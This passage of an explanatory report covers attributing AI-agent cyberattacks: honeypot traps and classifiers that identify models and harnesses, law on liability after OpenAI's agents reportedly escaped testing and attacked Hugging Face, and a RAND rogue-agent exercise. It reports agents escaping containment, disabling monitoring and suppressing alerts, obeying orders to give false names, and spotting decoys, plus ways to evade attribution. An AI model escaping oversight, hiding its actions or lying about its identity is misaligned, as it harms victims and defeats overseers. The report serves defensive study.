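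The text classifier breaks each text an agent wrote into fragments of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to fragments that are rare in other texts. The weighted counts form a list of numbers, or vector. An attack's fingerprint, $f$, is the average of the vectors for everything the agent wrote during the attack. A model's template, $T_m$, is the average of the fingerprints from several attacks known to be by that model.

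To identify a new attack, the classifier first subtracts the average of all the known fingerprints, $\mu$, which removes what the models have in common. It then picks the model whose template is most similar to the fingerprint:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f - \mu,\; T_m - \mu)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their length, so it depends only on which fragments a model favours and in what proportions. An investigator can add a new model to the list with a few recorded attacks and no retraining. The researchers also tried more elaborate classifiers, which did no better on the models they were trained on and did worse on new ones.

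### How the harness gives itself away

The harness has less influence on what an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues identify the harness by how it runs commands. They built a trap disguised as a system for updating a fleet of computers, with a log that exposes three passwords or access tokens in different formats.

The log contains two kinds of access token and a password inside a web address. Some harnesses hide such secrets before the model reads them, and their rules differ. Hermes Agent shortens both tokens but leaves the password unchanged. OpenClaw hides the password and shortens only one of the tokens. OpenCode and Claude Code hide nothing. The agent then tries to log in with one of the three credentials, and the honeypot records which one it used and whether it was complete. A token with its middle removed in Hermes Agent's style identifies Hermes Agent.

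Time limits provide separate evidence about the harness. The trap leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. The agent expects a quick reply, so it usually sets no limit of its own, and the harness's default applies. One harness closes the request after 30 seconds. Another returns control to the model after 60 seconds but leaves the request running, so the trap receives new requests while the old one is still open. The trap also invites the agent to check several computers at once, to test whether the harness runs the checks together or one after another.

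Each observation rules out some harnesses, and the investigator keeps those that fit every observation. The researchers took the defaults from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the method can identify a harness that has never attacked the trap before. The method goes wrong when the model overrides the harness, for example by setting its own time limit or requesting its checks one at a time.

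### How well the traps worked

The main experiment gave agents one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or getting in without being noticed. Guessing at random among 15 models would be right 7% of the time. Declared names alone identified the right model in 84 to 90% of runs, depending on the trap, while prose alone identified it in 36 to 54%. On the two traps that collected prose, using a valid name where there was one and the prose otherwise identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs.

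Adding the prose therefore raised overall accuracy by only two or three percentage points over using declared names alone. It helped most with the models that declared their names least often. For Tencent's Hy3, accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. Prose alone identified GLM-5.3 correctly only 21% of the time, so an investigator would usually misidentify that model if it hadn't declared a name.

Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers tested the combined method on a harness or a type of task that the classifier had not seen. This is reassuring, since a defender can't know in advance what an attacker will be trying to do. But the researchers had tuned the traps with simulated attacks by five of the 15 models, so the results may be somewhat worse for other models. The 15 include few of the strongest commercial models, because most of those refused to carry out the attacks. The researchers could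 test Claude Opus 5 only through a programme that gives approved security researchers wider access.

The method identified the correct harness from four candidates in 92% of runs. In nearly half of all runs, it found evidence of one harness that the model could not have produced by itself, and it made no mistakes in those runs. Three of the six errors came from sessions too short for the trap to collect useful evidence. The percentages imply only about 70 runs. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of that harness from that of the model.

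### Agents told to lie

An operator who knows about these traps can tell an agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models. They instructed each agent never to reveal what it was and supplied another real model's name to use instead. The agents obeyed in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared name fell from 95% to 8%, and so did that of the combined method, which accepts any valid name. The accuracy of identification from prose fell only from 81% to 77%.

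As a simple fix, the researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if it belongs to a model whose writing the classifier already knows, and otherwise identifying the model from its prose. This raised the combined method's accuracy from 8% to 79%, but it worked because all three false names in the experiment belonged to models the classifier didn't know. If an operator chose the name of a model the classifier knows, the method would accept the false name. It might be better to always compare the declared name with the classifier's guess from the prose and treat a mismatch as a warning, though for GLM-5.3 the two would differ most of the time even when the declared name was true.

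The 77% figure is probably optimistic too. In the main experiment, where the tasks varied, the classifier was right at most 54% of the time from prose alone. Here all the agents had the same task, and the classifier had been trained on every model, harness and task involved. The operators' instructions also concerned only the name, and nobody told the agents to write like another model or used a second model to rephrase their text.

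### Other ways of identifying a model

Several other methods have scored higher, but in tests that were easier or gave the investigator more control. The closest is Trace, which Ediga and Chattopadhyay described in 2026. It identifies a model from the commands an agent types on a honeypot, without needing a declared name or any prose. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it named the right model family in 98% of sessions. The test used seven models, each from a different family, in a single attack scenario. It therefore did not show whether Trace can distinguish two versions of the same model, such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, or identify a model doing an unfamiliar task.

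*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a company that claims to offer one model is secretly using a cheaper one. The investigator asks the agent to copy awkward strings of characters into a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. Models divide text into pieces differently, so they fail on different strings, and they also try different repairs when the tool returns an error. The method identified the right model 96% of the time among six older ones, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

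The order of those repairs helps distinguish closely related models. The small and large versions of Llama 3 divide text identically, and using the first error alone to tell them apart was no better than chance. Adding the order of repairs raised accuracy for that pair from 50% to 93%. All the substitute models were instructed to claim to be GPT-4o, but this did not change how they handled the strings.

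A victim can't use this method as it stands, because the investigator has to give the agent its instructions and see every failed attempt. Accuracy also depended on the number of strings, rising from 65% with one to 93% with ten and 96% with 50. A honeypot could perhaps include such a string in something an attacker wants to copy, but the attacker might well leave before copying ten of them.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a method that identified the model behind a chatbot from a few turns of ordinary conversation, with 98% accuracy over six models. The method relied on about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions. It also relies on prose, and most intruders produce far less of it than chatbots do, so the method suits scams better than network intrusions.

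### Linking attacks to each other

An investigator may care more about whether two attacks came from the same source than about the name of the model. White and colleagues also trained a system to judge whether two conversations were with the same agent (the same model with the same standing instructions), even when the agent was new to the system.

They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). The system gives each pair of conversations a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same agent scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from different agents. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This differs from the share of pairs the system classifies correctly, which depends on how high a score the investigator requires to call a pair a match.

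The AUC rose from 0.77 with one conversation from each agent to 0.94 with 50. On real conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim, the AUC was 0.96 at first. Scammers sending the same message twice had inflated that figure, and it fell to 0.81 after the researchers removed the repeats. In a separate test, having another model rephrase every reply lowered the AUC by about 0.10.

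A system with an AUC of 0.94 can still produce mostly false matches. At one setting, the 50-conversation system recognised 76% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 7.3% of non-matching pairs. If only 1% of the pairs an investigator checks come from the same agent, about 10% of the reported matches will be correct. Those matches can help the investigator decide which pairs to examine first, but they would be a poor basis for an accusation.

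Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, try to link attacks on a company that uses several AI agents. An attacker might send a malicious instruction to the company's programming agent, and a reworded version to its customer-service agent an hour later. Each agent's safeguards would have only one odd request to examine. But if all the requests pass through a shared gateway, an investigator there can compare them. Their method, A2FV, scores each pair of sessions on the sequence of tools that the company's agents used and on the style of the attacker's prompts. It gives timing no weight because timing was so uninformative in their data.

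A2FV reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than a pair from different campaigns 82% of the time. Existing detectors, which judge one session at a time, scored about 0.52 when the researchers adapted them for this task. But the attackers in the data were artificial, and each tended to write in its own style. The AUC fell to 0.60 in a harder test, where one attacker wrote in two styles and different attackers shared a style. A real group that uses a model to write its prompts could easily vary their style. Park and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which sessions an analyst should look at together, and don't claim that it can identify the attacker.

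### What 90% accuracy means for a rare or unknown model

A classifier that is right 90% of the time overall can be wrong about half the time when it names a rare model. Suppose it chooses among 15 models and is equally accurate on each. A rare model, R, carries out ten of 1,000 attacks, and the classifier labels nine of them correctly. The other 14 models carry out 990 attacks, of which it mislabels 99. If it spreads those errors evenly over the wrong names, it labels about seven of these attacks "R". The label "R" is therefore correct for nine of about 16 attacks, or 56% of the time.

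Errors are rarely spread so evenly, because classifiers tend to confuse similar models. On one of the shibboleth traps, agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash tended to shorten their name to GLM-5.3, which is a different model. The table below shows how the result changes if a popular model resembles R, or if some attackers use models that aren't on the list. In every row, R carries out ten of the 1,000 attacks.

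| Who carries out the other 990 attacks | Correct "R" labels | False "R" labels | How often an "R" label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 other listed models, with errors spread evenly | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| The same, but one model carries out 500 and the classifier labels 5% of those "R" | 9 | 29 | 24% |
| Listed models carry out 790 and unlisted models 200, spread evenly over all 15 labels | 9 | 19 | 32% |
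| The same, but the 200 are by one new model and half get the label "R" | 9 | 106 | 8% |

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of models is wrong about every attack by an unlisted model. If it is 90% accurate on attacks by listed models, and a fifth of attacks come from unlisted ones, its overall accuracy is 72%. New models come out every few weeks, so this will be a common problem.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies agents from how they use a website, and it distinguishes two versions of the task. In the closed version, the classifier must label every visitor as one of the agents in its training data. In the open version, it can also label a visitor "unknown". The researchers test the open version by leaving one agent out of the training data and checking whether the classifier labels that agent "unknown".

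Pasquini and colleagues call their text classifier open-set because they can add models to it easily, but the version they describe always picks the nearest model on its list. Adding an "unknown" label would help. If the classifier gave that label to 80% of the attacks by unlisted models in the third row of the table, but also to 10% of the rest, an "R" label would be right about 51% of the time instead of 32%.

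A declared name can identify a model the researchers have never tested, because it doesn't have to be matched against a list of known writing styles. This has happened at least once with a real attacker, when a trap in a small trial on the open internet identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the experiments.

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models wrote alike, a classifier trained to recognize GPT-5.6 Sol might have labeled both as that model. The label would have been wrong for most of the agents, but Hugging Face would still have known to contact OpenAI.

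### From the model to the operator

Identifying a popular model, like identifying a shared framework, does little to show who used it. Suppose investigators give group A a 20% chance of being behind an attack. The group uses a certain DeepSeek model in 60% of its attacks, and other attackers use it in 30% of theirs. If investigators were certain that this attack used the model, Bayes' rule would raise the probability that group A was responsible to 33%. If they relied on the 90% classifier from the last example instead, the probability would still be about 33%. A more accurate classifier would hardly help, mainly because so many other attackers use the same model.

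If only 2% of other attackers used this model in the same obscure harness, while group A did so in 60% of its attacks, the probability would rise to 88%. But a group can often switch to a different model by changing a line in a configuration file, and other groups can copy its choice. An attacker who wanted to frame group A could run the same model in the same harness. Unlike the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, this would leave no mismatch to find, because the attacker would really be using the same model as group A.

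The same problem affects attempts to link attacks by their instructions. White and colleagues treat a shared model and shared standing instructions as a good sign that two scammers belong to one criminal organisation. That may often be true, but criminals also sell and copy each other's scripts.

Knowing the model is probably most useful for identifying which provider to ask for records. Many companies offer the same open-weight models, but the name the agent gives may show which company an attacker used. The traps prompt agents for the name in the form their supplier uses, and some agents in the experiment gave a name beginning with "openrouter", after OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If a real attacker's agent gave such a name truthfully, investigators would know of a company that might have the customer's records. Pasquini and colleagues ignore this part of the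 name when scoring their results, so it isn't clear how often it would be right.

### Agents that recognise honeypots

All the honeypot methods require the attacker to stay and interact with the decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how often AI agents recognise honeypots, using three models and 1,544 attack reports. With ordinary instructions, the agents identified 19% of the decoys. When told what to look for, they identified 97%. They mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time, so an attacker that avoided every suspected decoy would miss few real targets.

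The agents in both groups found nearly the same evidence, but those with ordinary instructions rarely took it as a sign of deception. An operator can therefore make an agent much better at avoiding decoys just by changing its instructions.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacking agent was given separate detection tools and faced eight decoys and twelve real machines. Before the agent broke in, the tools identified four of the eight decoys and did not mistake any real machines for decoys. After a break-in, they identified all eight. The detection rate after a break-in is likely to be lower elsewhere, because the researchers had configured the decoys and the real machines in this controlled test to behave differently. Detection before a break-in is more worrying for defenders, since an agent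 that leaves at that stage provides very little evidence.

Both studies used widely available honeypots, and researchers have been publishing the weaknesses of these for years. Shibboleth traps are new and seem harder to spot. None of the agents that Pasquini and colleagues checked treated the request for a model name as hostile during the attack, though two out of nine mentioned it when the researchers asked afterwards whether the machine was a decoy. Those agents had no special instructions about honeypots, so the 19% is the fairer comparison.

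This advantage probably won't last. The researchers are publishing their code, which attackers can also read, and they expect any form of deception to lose its value as it becomes known. They propose to keep generating new traps automatically. Even if that works, careful operators are the most likely to warn their agents about decoys, so honeypots, like leaked logs, will mostly expose careless attackers. An agent that recognises a trap can also stay and name whichever model its operator wants the defender to blame.

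## Who answers for an attack nobody ordered: California's suit against OpenAI and the law on states

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face and other attacks by its agents. OpenAI accepts that its agents caused the intrusion, and the records show that no person intended it, but neither fact settles whether the company is legally responsible, because the law often treats cause, intent and responsibility separately. If a dog in California bites a passer-by, for example, the owner generally has to pay, even if nobody intended it and the dog had never bitten anyone before.

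No court can fine or jail an AI agent, so either a person, a company or a state is responsible for what it does, or nobody is.

### The case against OpenAI

Bonta relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets officials act against anything, such as a polluted river, that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

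Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but removed safeguards for those tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings OpenAI's staff received in June and early July make that claim much easier to support.

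The complaint seems slightly wrong about how OpenAI learned it had lost control. Bonta writes that the company claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its staff had begun stopping the agents before that conversation, though they had not linked the agents to Hugging Face.

The suit also covers much more than one intrusion. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of the incidents. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

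He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person deceived, and OpenAI has so many users that the total could be far higher. An order to change its practices could still matter more than the money, because it could govern how OpenAI tests its next models.

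OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta was still presenting the suit as new in a 22 November newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December, and the allegations remain unproved.

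Four non-profit groups had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip came from an Anthropic model, so Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not alone. This may not help OpenAI much in court, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every lab has identified.

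### Why computer crime law fits badly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law on hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

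The difference is what the person meant to do. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread faster than he had planned and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, meant their agents to stay inside a test environment.

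Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They suggest that a company might violate the CFAA's clause on recklessly caused damage by switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet. But the clause also requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done. The paper also cites a case in which Porsche's remote update allegedly damaged its customers' cars, but Porsche intended to send that update.

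A prosecutor might instead try to use the agents' own intent, but the law does not recognise an AI system as having any. A company's criminal liability usually depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains. The agents' written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was unethical, which would have been powerful evidence if an employee had written it.

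The remaining route is wilful blindness, which lets a court treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests the doctrine could apply to a company that avoids asking how its agents achieve their goals. OpenAI's responders did investigate the alerts but failed to understand what they had found, which looks more like carelessness than a decision not to know.

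Alston & Bird distinguishes agents that a user orders to hack, agents that follow vague instructions into a crime, and agents that do something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. OpenAI's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the instructions were narrow but the task was hacking and there had been warnings. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI agents. Prosecutors must still prove intent, and no court has yet decided how that requirement applies to an agent acting by itself.

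Civil courts have begun applying the same statute to agents. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI browser kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, with the customers' permission, after Amazon had told it to stop. A judge found that Amazon was likely to win on some claims, but as of July 2026 the order against Perplexity was on hold during an appeal. The judge focused on Amazon having refused permission and did not require a person to have directed each visit. That reasoning helps a victim whose attacker knew its agents were getting in, but OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing so.

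### Negligence and consumer protection

Negligence fits an unordered attack better because it concerns what a defendant should have done, whatever it intended. Victims would have to show that an AI company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, as legal experts told the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A well-known American formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats a defendant as negligent for skipping a precaution if

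$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 million, and would prevent a break-in that does $20 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in is 2%, the expected loss is $400,000, and going without the monitoring is reasonable. If two warnings raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $4 million, and going without it is negligent. Judges rarely have such numbers, but the example shows why the alerts in June and July matter so much to the case against OpenAI.

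Pusateri's point about other labs would carry some weight, because courts consider what is normal in an industry. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports testimony to Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. But an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

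Hugging Face might still find it hard to sue for negligence. Its losses were mostly staff time and the cost of rebuilding systems, and California courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Its chief executive also praised OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta can sue without waiting for a victim to sue first.

The Unfair Competition Law also helps Bonta because a business practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. He therefore has to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct, and much of the evidence of that conduct is in OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI could reply that its promises were too general to mislead a reasonable customer.

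The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts used nuisance law to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. Bonta also needs to show a danger that a court could still remove, and the July attack is over. That is presumably why he cites OpenAI's October admission that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

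In either type of case, OpenAI can't escape liability just by saying that its agents acted autonomously. A recent California law, AB 316, bans that defence in civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### European rules

Lawsuits come after the damage, while the European Union relies more on rules that companies must meet beforehand. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that these rules suit ordinary software better than agents. The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and has no separate category for agents. European certification assumes that a product that passes a test will keep behaving the same way. But an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and data, so one that passes today may act differently next month.

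They also think the rules focus too much on the companies that develop models and too little on those that deploy them. They recommend limits on what a deployed agent can reach, logs of its actions, reports of serious failures and a way to suspend agents whose behaviour changes. These measures would probably help with agents already in use, but they might have done less to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test. OpenAI already kept detailed logs, so requiring them would have achieved little without a duty to stop the agents.

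The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's AI agent attacks another country, international law applies instead.

### An army's agent attacks the wrong country

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) predicts that states will build fully autonomous agents for cyber operations and warns that researchers have paid too little attention to losing control of them. An army unit in country A could launch such an agent against military railways in country B. The agent could then discover that the railways share a software supplier with hospitals in country C, break into the supplier and shut the hospitals down, even though nobody in A wanted to attack C.

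The main rules on whether A is responsible are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept much of their content as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it as law. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

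Under Article 4, anything a state organ, such as an army, does in that capacity is an act of the state. The articles don't mention AI agents, but the simplest reading is that an agent is equipment, so its attack is part of the conduct of the military unit using it, just as a misdirected missile's flight would be.

Article 7 adds that a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. In 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican soldiers sent to protect several Americans from a mob fired on the Americans instead. If an officer in A had aimed the agent at C against orders, A would still be responsible for the attack under Article 7. If the officers followed their orders and only the agent strayed, Article 7 may not be needed, because no official exceeded any authority and Article 4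 already covers the unit's decision to launch.

A could still deny that it broke any rule. According to the Commission's commentary, there is no general requirement of intent, but particular obligations may have one. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercive acts, and it would be hard to show that A meant to coerce a country it never meant to attack. C could argue instead that A violated C's sovereignty. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can do this, but the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A's lack of intent therefore matters more to whether the attack was unlawful than to whether it is attributable to A.

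### If a contractor launched it

If A's army hired a company to attack the railways and the company launched the agent, C would normally have to rely on Article 8, because an ordinary contractor is not a state organ. Under that article, private people's conduct counts as the state's if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

A instructed the company to attack B, so the attack on C exceeded its instructions. The Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. C could argue that breaking into suppliers is a normal way to reach a protected target, so the harm to its hospitals was incidental. A could answer that it ordered an attack on one country's railways, and that hospitals in another country were unrelated to that mission.

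C could also try to prove control, but the standard is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which they happened. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ declined to adopt that test in 2007.

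| Who launched the agent | Relevant articles | Does the attack on C count as A's act? |
|---|---|---|
| An army unit, whose agent strayed from B to C | 4 | Yes |
| An army unit, with an officer aiming it at C against orders | 4 and 7 | Yes |
| A company that A's law empowers to carry out cyber operations for the state | 5 and 7 | Probably |
| A contractor, with A's officers directing the operation as it ran | 8 | Probably |
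| A contractor told to attack B and then left alone | 8 | Disputed |
| A company acting for its own purposes | None | No, unless A later adopts the attack as its own |

Article 5, in the third row, covers bodies that are not part of the state but exercise some of its official powers.

The fifth row is the most troubling, because autonomy can weaken the evidence of control. A human contractor might need the army's help and approval at each stage, which would leave a trail of messages, but an agent needs less of both. A state that wanted to avoid responsibility could hire a contractor, give a broad instruction and have no further involvement. One answer is to treat launching the agent as the relevant conduct. If A instructed the company to release an agent that both knew was likely to stray, it seems reasonable to hold A responsible for the straying too, but no international court has ruled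 on this.

The attack on Hugging Face belongs in the last row. OpenAI was testing its own models for its own purposes, so the attack was not an act of the United States. If the company had been Chinese, the attack would not have been an act of China either, unless China had instructed or controlled it. But that might not have prevented the crisis Schneier imagines.

### The disputed duty of due diligence

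A state may have duties even when an attack is not its own act. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Lawyers call the effort this duty requires "due diligence."

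Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands and Germany hold that it does. The United Kingdom and the United States have said that state practice does not yet support such a rule. UN experts included a similar expectation in a list of voluntary norms in 2015, and each side can use that list to support its own view. Supporters also disagree about whether a state must actually know of an attack or only ought to know, and how much it must do to stop one. (Csernatoni and Pawlak also recommend "due diligence", but they mean the OECD's guidance for companies on managing the risks of AI.)

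To show that the United States breached this duty when an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health database, Australia would probably have to prove that the United States knew or should have known that agents were attacking from its territory, and failed to take reasonable steps. That would be difficult for the early incidents, since OpenAI itself had not noticed some of what its agents were doing. After the disclosures of July to September, American officials would find it harder to claim ignorance of the next attack. The duty requires reasonable effort, not success, so evidence that they had investigated and demanded better safeguards would count in their favour.

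### Proof in court and in intelligence

Even a clear rule on responsibility is of little use to a country that can't prove its case. US intelligence analysts may call a conclusion "likely" if they think it has a 55% chance of being true. That would be just enough in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more probable than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which has no official percentage but is far higher. For the gravest charges against states, the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence.

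After a mine damaged a US frigate in the Persian Gulf in 1988, the United States blamed Iran, pointing to other mines from the same area with Iranian serial numbers. In 2003 the ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that it was not enough to hold Iran responsible. A match in rare code is also inconclusive, since somebody else might have used the same code.

A claim under Article 8 has several parts, and each adds uncertainty. Suppose C's analysts are 90% sure that a certain contractor launched the agent and, if it did, 70% sure that A controlled the operation. The chance that both are true is 63%. An analyst could call that "likely", and if a judge accepted the estimates, it would meet the usual civil standard but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

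Judges and analysts also work under different conditions. A court hears both sides and, if the evidence is inconclusive, usually decides against whoever has to prove the claim. An intelligence service may be unable to show its best evidence without exposing a source, and a minister may need its best guess the same day. The UK government could announce that Russian military intelligence was "almost certainly" behind Olympic Destroyer without having to convince a judge. A grand jury could indict the six officers on probable cause, a much lower standard than a trial would require. A government that retaliates also bears the legal risk of blaming the wrong state.

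The attacker's identity is not in dispute in California's suit. The relevant evidence concerns what OpenAI's staff knew before 9 July and what they did about it.

### Whether autonomy leaves a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". If nobody can predict or control what a machine will do, he reasoned, it is unfair to blame its maker or its user, and there is nobody else to blame. Several lawyers and policy researchers make similar arguments about agents. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes uncertainty over how computer crime law applies when no operator directed the intrusion. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that the international rules on sovereignty, attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent.

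A related problem arises in the law of war, which protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's guidance, an act normally counts as taking a direct part only if it causes harm in one step. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* argues that this test fails for a civilian who launches an autonomous cyber system, because the system makes the decisions that cause the harm after the civilian has stopped taking part.

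Others think the supposed gap is an excuse. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security firm Trend Micro accepts that an agent can act on its own but says this doesn't change who is responsible. In his view, a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with fewer safeguards and fails to contain it has made three decisions and is accountable for each. If a bank's fraud-detection software froze every customer's account, he argues, nobody would let the bank blame the software.

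Werner is right about most civil cases. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted which company their agents would attack, but negligence law usually requires only that they could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and they were running hacking tests with agents that had already escaped. Yazdinejad and colleagues also go too far about states. Article 4 makes state A responsible for its army's conduct whatever its officers intended, and the ICJ held Albania responsible without finding out who had laid the mines or why.

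The case for a gap is stronger in criminal law, and it may be right to leave one there. It would be hard to justify imprisoning an engineer who neither intended nor expected a break-in, and a legislature that disagreed could create an offence of reckless testing. The gap for contractors under Article 8 is harder to defend because a state could exploit it.

Even where the law is clear, a plaintiff has to know whom to sue. California can sue OpenAI because OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. If an open-weight model running on servers rented under a false name attacks a hospital, the person who ran it may be just as liable for negligence, but the hospital would first have to find them.

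## Deciding before the attacker is known: RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government under attack, unlike a court, may have to act within hours, before anyone has found the attacker. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, put groups of officials and analysts in that position in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting that spring.

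The players took the roles of the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. There were also reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

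In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

The exercise's scenario goes far beyond any of the real cases of 2025 and 2026. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, mainly because there have been too few experts to carry them out. He expects agents to ease that shortage, which would make an attack on this scale more plausible than past experience suggests.

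### What the players recommended

In all four runs, the players spent much of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because nearly every other decision depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players would have had to choose between these responses.

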